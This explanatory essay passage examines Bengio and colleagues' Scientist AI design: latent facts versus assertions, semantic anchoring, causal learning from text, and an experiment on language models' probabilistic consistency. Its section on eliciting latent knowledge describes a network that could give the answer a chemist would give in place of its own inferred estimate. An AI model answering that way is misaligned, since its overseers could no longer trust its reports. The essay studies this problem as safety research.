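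This works only if the source's behaviour depends on the truth. If S would assert X with probability 0.8 whether or not X is true, the record has the same probability whatever the Predictor estimates for X, so it provides no gradient for that estimate.

Bengio and colleagues require a loss function whose only minimum is the posterior given the whole dataset and a broad prior, such as one that favours short causal descriptions. They don't give a specific function.

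### One fact behind many reports

The proposal depends on the assumption, called factual latent dominance, that with enough data, the causal models with the highest posterior probability will typically use facts, and not only assertions, to explain the records. The main argument for this is that one fact can explain assertions in many contexts, whereas a model of assertions alone must account for each context separately.

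Suppose three kinds of source write about C, and each report says either that it is toxic or that it isn't:

| Source | Says "toxic" if C is toxic | Says "toxic" if C isn't | Effect of saying "toxic" on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article | 90% | 10% | × 9 |
| Newspaper | 75% | 25% | × 3 |
| Forum post | 60% | 40% | × 1.5 |

The odds that C is toxic start even. Six forum posts then say that it is, and two journal articles say that it isn't. If the reports are independent given the truth, each post multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each article divides them by 9. The odds become 1.5⁶/9² = 0.14, so the probability that C is toxic is 12%, even though three quarters of the sources say it is.

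A newspaper that has never mentioned C will now call it toxic with probability 0.12 × 0.75 + 0.88 × 0.25 = 0.31. The model can learn the reliability figure of 0.75 from newspaper reports on other compounds. A model with a separate probability for each source and compound would need newspaper reports on C itself, and far more parameters.

Bengio and colleagues add that facts constrain one another. If C is toxic to fish, it can't also be harmless to them, so evidence for one claim is evidence against the other. Records of assertions lack this constraint, because two people can contradict each other and both records will still be accurate.

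But a model of assertions doesn't have to treat every context separately. As with the clinic's symptoms, it can multiply the odds by a factor for each earlier report and get the same 31% without a variable named "C is toxic". The argument makes it likely that a compact model will contain something that works like a common cause of the reports, but it needn't represent whether C is in fact toxic.

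Sometimes the common cause is another report. Suppose twenty forum posts call C toxic and the same two articles disagree. The probability that C is toxic is 98% if the posts are independent, but 2% if all twenty were copied from a single post, because they then count as one report. To get this right, the Explainer must propose a latent statement that the posts were copied.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Bengio gave the example of people who say that the Earth is flat. However many people say this, a good model should explain their claims by the beliefs of their group, because the claims conflict with everything else known about the planet. The assumption is only that facts typically play a central role, so it allows for such cases.

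### What "X is true" might come to mean

Suppose the data about compounds consist entirely of reports. The latent variable behind the reports about a compound C could be whether C is toxic or whether people of a certain kind accept that it is. Both can fit the reports equally well, so this is an identifiability problem that more reports of the same kind won't solve. Requiring the model to have a latent variable called "C is toxic" doesn't determine which of the two that variable represents.

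The paper's answer is semantic anchoring. The Predictor encounters the claim in paraphrases, translations and measurements, and alongside other claims that imply or contradict it. The same words name both the latent variable and what the sources assert. Bengio and colleagues argue that a latent variable with some other meaning would fit part of this evidence badly and would need a longer description to handle the exceptions.

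Measurements are the strongest anchor, but one for each compound isn't enough to distinguish "C is toxic" from "people accept that C is toxic". Suppose the accepted view is right about 90% of compounds, whether it calls them toxic or harmless, and a laboratory test is right 95% of the time. When people accept that a compound is toxic, the test will show no harm with probability 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14. A latent variable that means "people accept that C is toxic" can reproduce this figure exactly.

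A second independent test separates the two meanings. If the first test showed no harm, the second will also show none with probability 0.66, because the compound probably isn't toxic. The accepted view hasn't changed, so a model with only that view as a latent variable still gives a probability of 0.14 that the second test will show no harm. To fit compounds that laboratories have tested twice, the model needs something more, and a variable for toxicity itself is a natural addition.

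Most of the other anchors do little to distinguish truth from accepted opinion. People who accept that C is toxic to fish also accept paraphrases and translations of the claim, and most of what obviously follows from it. A Predictor that had learned "accepted" in place of "true" would therefore pass nearly all such checks. It might not need a much longer description either, because the substitution is the same for every claim. So the argument from description length rules out odd private meanings better than it rules out "accepted".

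Anchoring should work best in fields with repeated measurements, such as chemistry. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that for most topics people want to ask about, including what others actually want, the only evidence is usually what people have said. For these topics, the factual meaning would have to carry over from other fields. Bengio and colleagues assume it will, because language builds new statements from familiar parts.

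They also say that weak anchoring should make the Predictor uncertain or lead the system to withhold an answer. An exact posterior would give both meanings some probability if the data couldn't distinguish them, but a trained network might settle on one, depending on its inductive bias, and answer confidently.

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on his research programme, Bengio (2025) conceded that he couldn't completely rule out such a drift in meaning. He suggested testing whether the meanings of the latent statements match an ordinary language model's interpretation of them. This could catch odd meanings, but it is a poor test for drift towards accepted opinion, because ordinary language models are also trained on what people write.

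### Eliciting latent knowledge

"ELK" in the talk's title stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model's answers to reflect what the model has inferred. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described it in 2021. Suppose a network predicts which rivers will lose their fish by estimating which compounds are toxic. When somebody asks whether C is toxic, the network could report its own estimate or give the answer a chemist would give. Training on chemists' answers can't teach it to report its own estimate when the chemists are wrong.

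Bengio and colleagues claim only a partial solution. Their system can list the latent statements behind a prediction, and training penalises the Predictor if the probabilities of those statements don't fit the conclusion. This makes it harder to attach a plausible but irrelevant explanation to an answer. However, the Predictor can also answer without the Explainer, and its network may encode beliefs that no sentence expresses. Shai and colleagues' transformers, for example, encoded beliefs as points in a fractal. Bengio and colleagues accept that their method could miss such beliefs.

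In his talk, Bengio argued for a weaker guarantee. With enough data and computation, the Predictor might still answer "unknown" about something it could work out, but people could trust it when it was highly confident that a statement was true or false. He thinks this is enough for safety because a cautious user can treat "unknown" as a reason not to act. The guarantee assumes, however, that the meaning of "true" has not changed.

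### Sorting facts from assertions

The design depends on correctly sorting the training text into facts and assertions, but Bengio and colleagues give only requirements for doing this, not a complete algorithm. If a claim's status is uncertain, the system should record it as an assertion, because the Predictor treats anything recorded as a fact as certain.

The boundary between factual statements and assertions is hard to draw. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement. In the paper, scientific theories that people communicate count as assertions, but the designers can give some scientific statements factual status.

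Measurements raise the same difficulty, because many reach the training text through someone's report. Suppose a journal article says the fish died in nine of ten tanks. If the system records this as an assertion, the measurement does less to fix the meaning of "toxic". If it records the deaths as fact, it will be certain of them even if the experiment was fabricated.

### Learning causes without acting

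Even accurate facts may not show what causes what. Suppose rivers that contain C also contain many dead fish. C may kill the fish, or factories may release C along with hot water that kills them. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about an earlier version of the proposal, objects that a system can't find the correct causal model without causal assumptions or actions of its own.

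A reply below the essay points out that some causal assumptions are easy to justify, such as that causes generally come before their effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. Another comment answers that knowing the order of events won't help much, and that relying on people's descriptions would produce an index of human knowledge instead of a scientist.

The 2026 paper restricts its causal models to those consistent with the order of events, but this doesn't settle the example, because the factories release both C and hot water before the fish die. A better reply is that the training data can include the results of experiments. Suppose a laboratory adds C to ten of twenty identical tanks, chosen at random, and fish die only in those ten. Hot water from factories can't explain that result. The Predictor can therefore use the laboratory's records to distinguish the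 two explanations without intervening itself.

For many questions, nobody has done the experiment, and a collection of text may not contain the interventions or changes in conditions that the earlier theorems require. The posterior should then remain divided between several causal models. The objection therefore limits what a system could learn about causes from text, but doesn't show that it could learn nothing.

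### What experiments have tested

Bengio and colleagues make assumptions about latent facts and language that they say anyone who builds the system should test where possible. They report no experiments, and no test of a trained Scientist AI Predictor appears to have been published by early October 2026.

The closest experiment is by Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, who tested whether seven existing language models give consistent probabilities when they have to infer a latent variable. In one question, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. From the records supplied, one of the sources, a gazette, is careful with probability 0.258. The plant will close with probability 0.114 if the gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability must therefore be

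0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked each model for these probabilities in separate conversations, then compared the model's direct answer with the probability implied by its other answers. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two differed by less than two percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when he reworded the questions. The inconsistencies were generally largest for claims made up of several linked parts.

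In the Scientist AI design, averaging over latent statements is supposed to improve predictions. In Potash's test, the answer calculated through the latent variable was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. This is weak evidence against the design, because nobody had trained these models for the task, and the experimenter, not an Explainer, chose the latent variables. A large inconsistency between the two answers was still a useful warning, since the direct answer then had two to five times the error it had when they were consistent.

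Consistency can't show what a latent statement means, however. A model that had learned "accepted" in place of "true" could give perfectly consistent probabilities.

Bengio and colleagues suggest testing factual questions on subjects that the training data cover mostly through assertions. Researchers could do this by inventing a world in which the accepted view of some compounds is wrong. They could train a Predictor on repeated fish tests for industrial chemicals, but for pesticides give it only people's reports and indirect evidence, such as anglers' catches. They could then ask whether a pesticide is toxic when people say it is but catches haven't fallen in the rivers it reaches. A Predictor that had learned what "toxic" means should give weight to the catches, whereas one that had learned "accepted as toxic" would repeat the reports.
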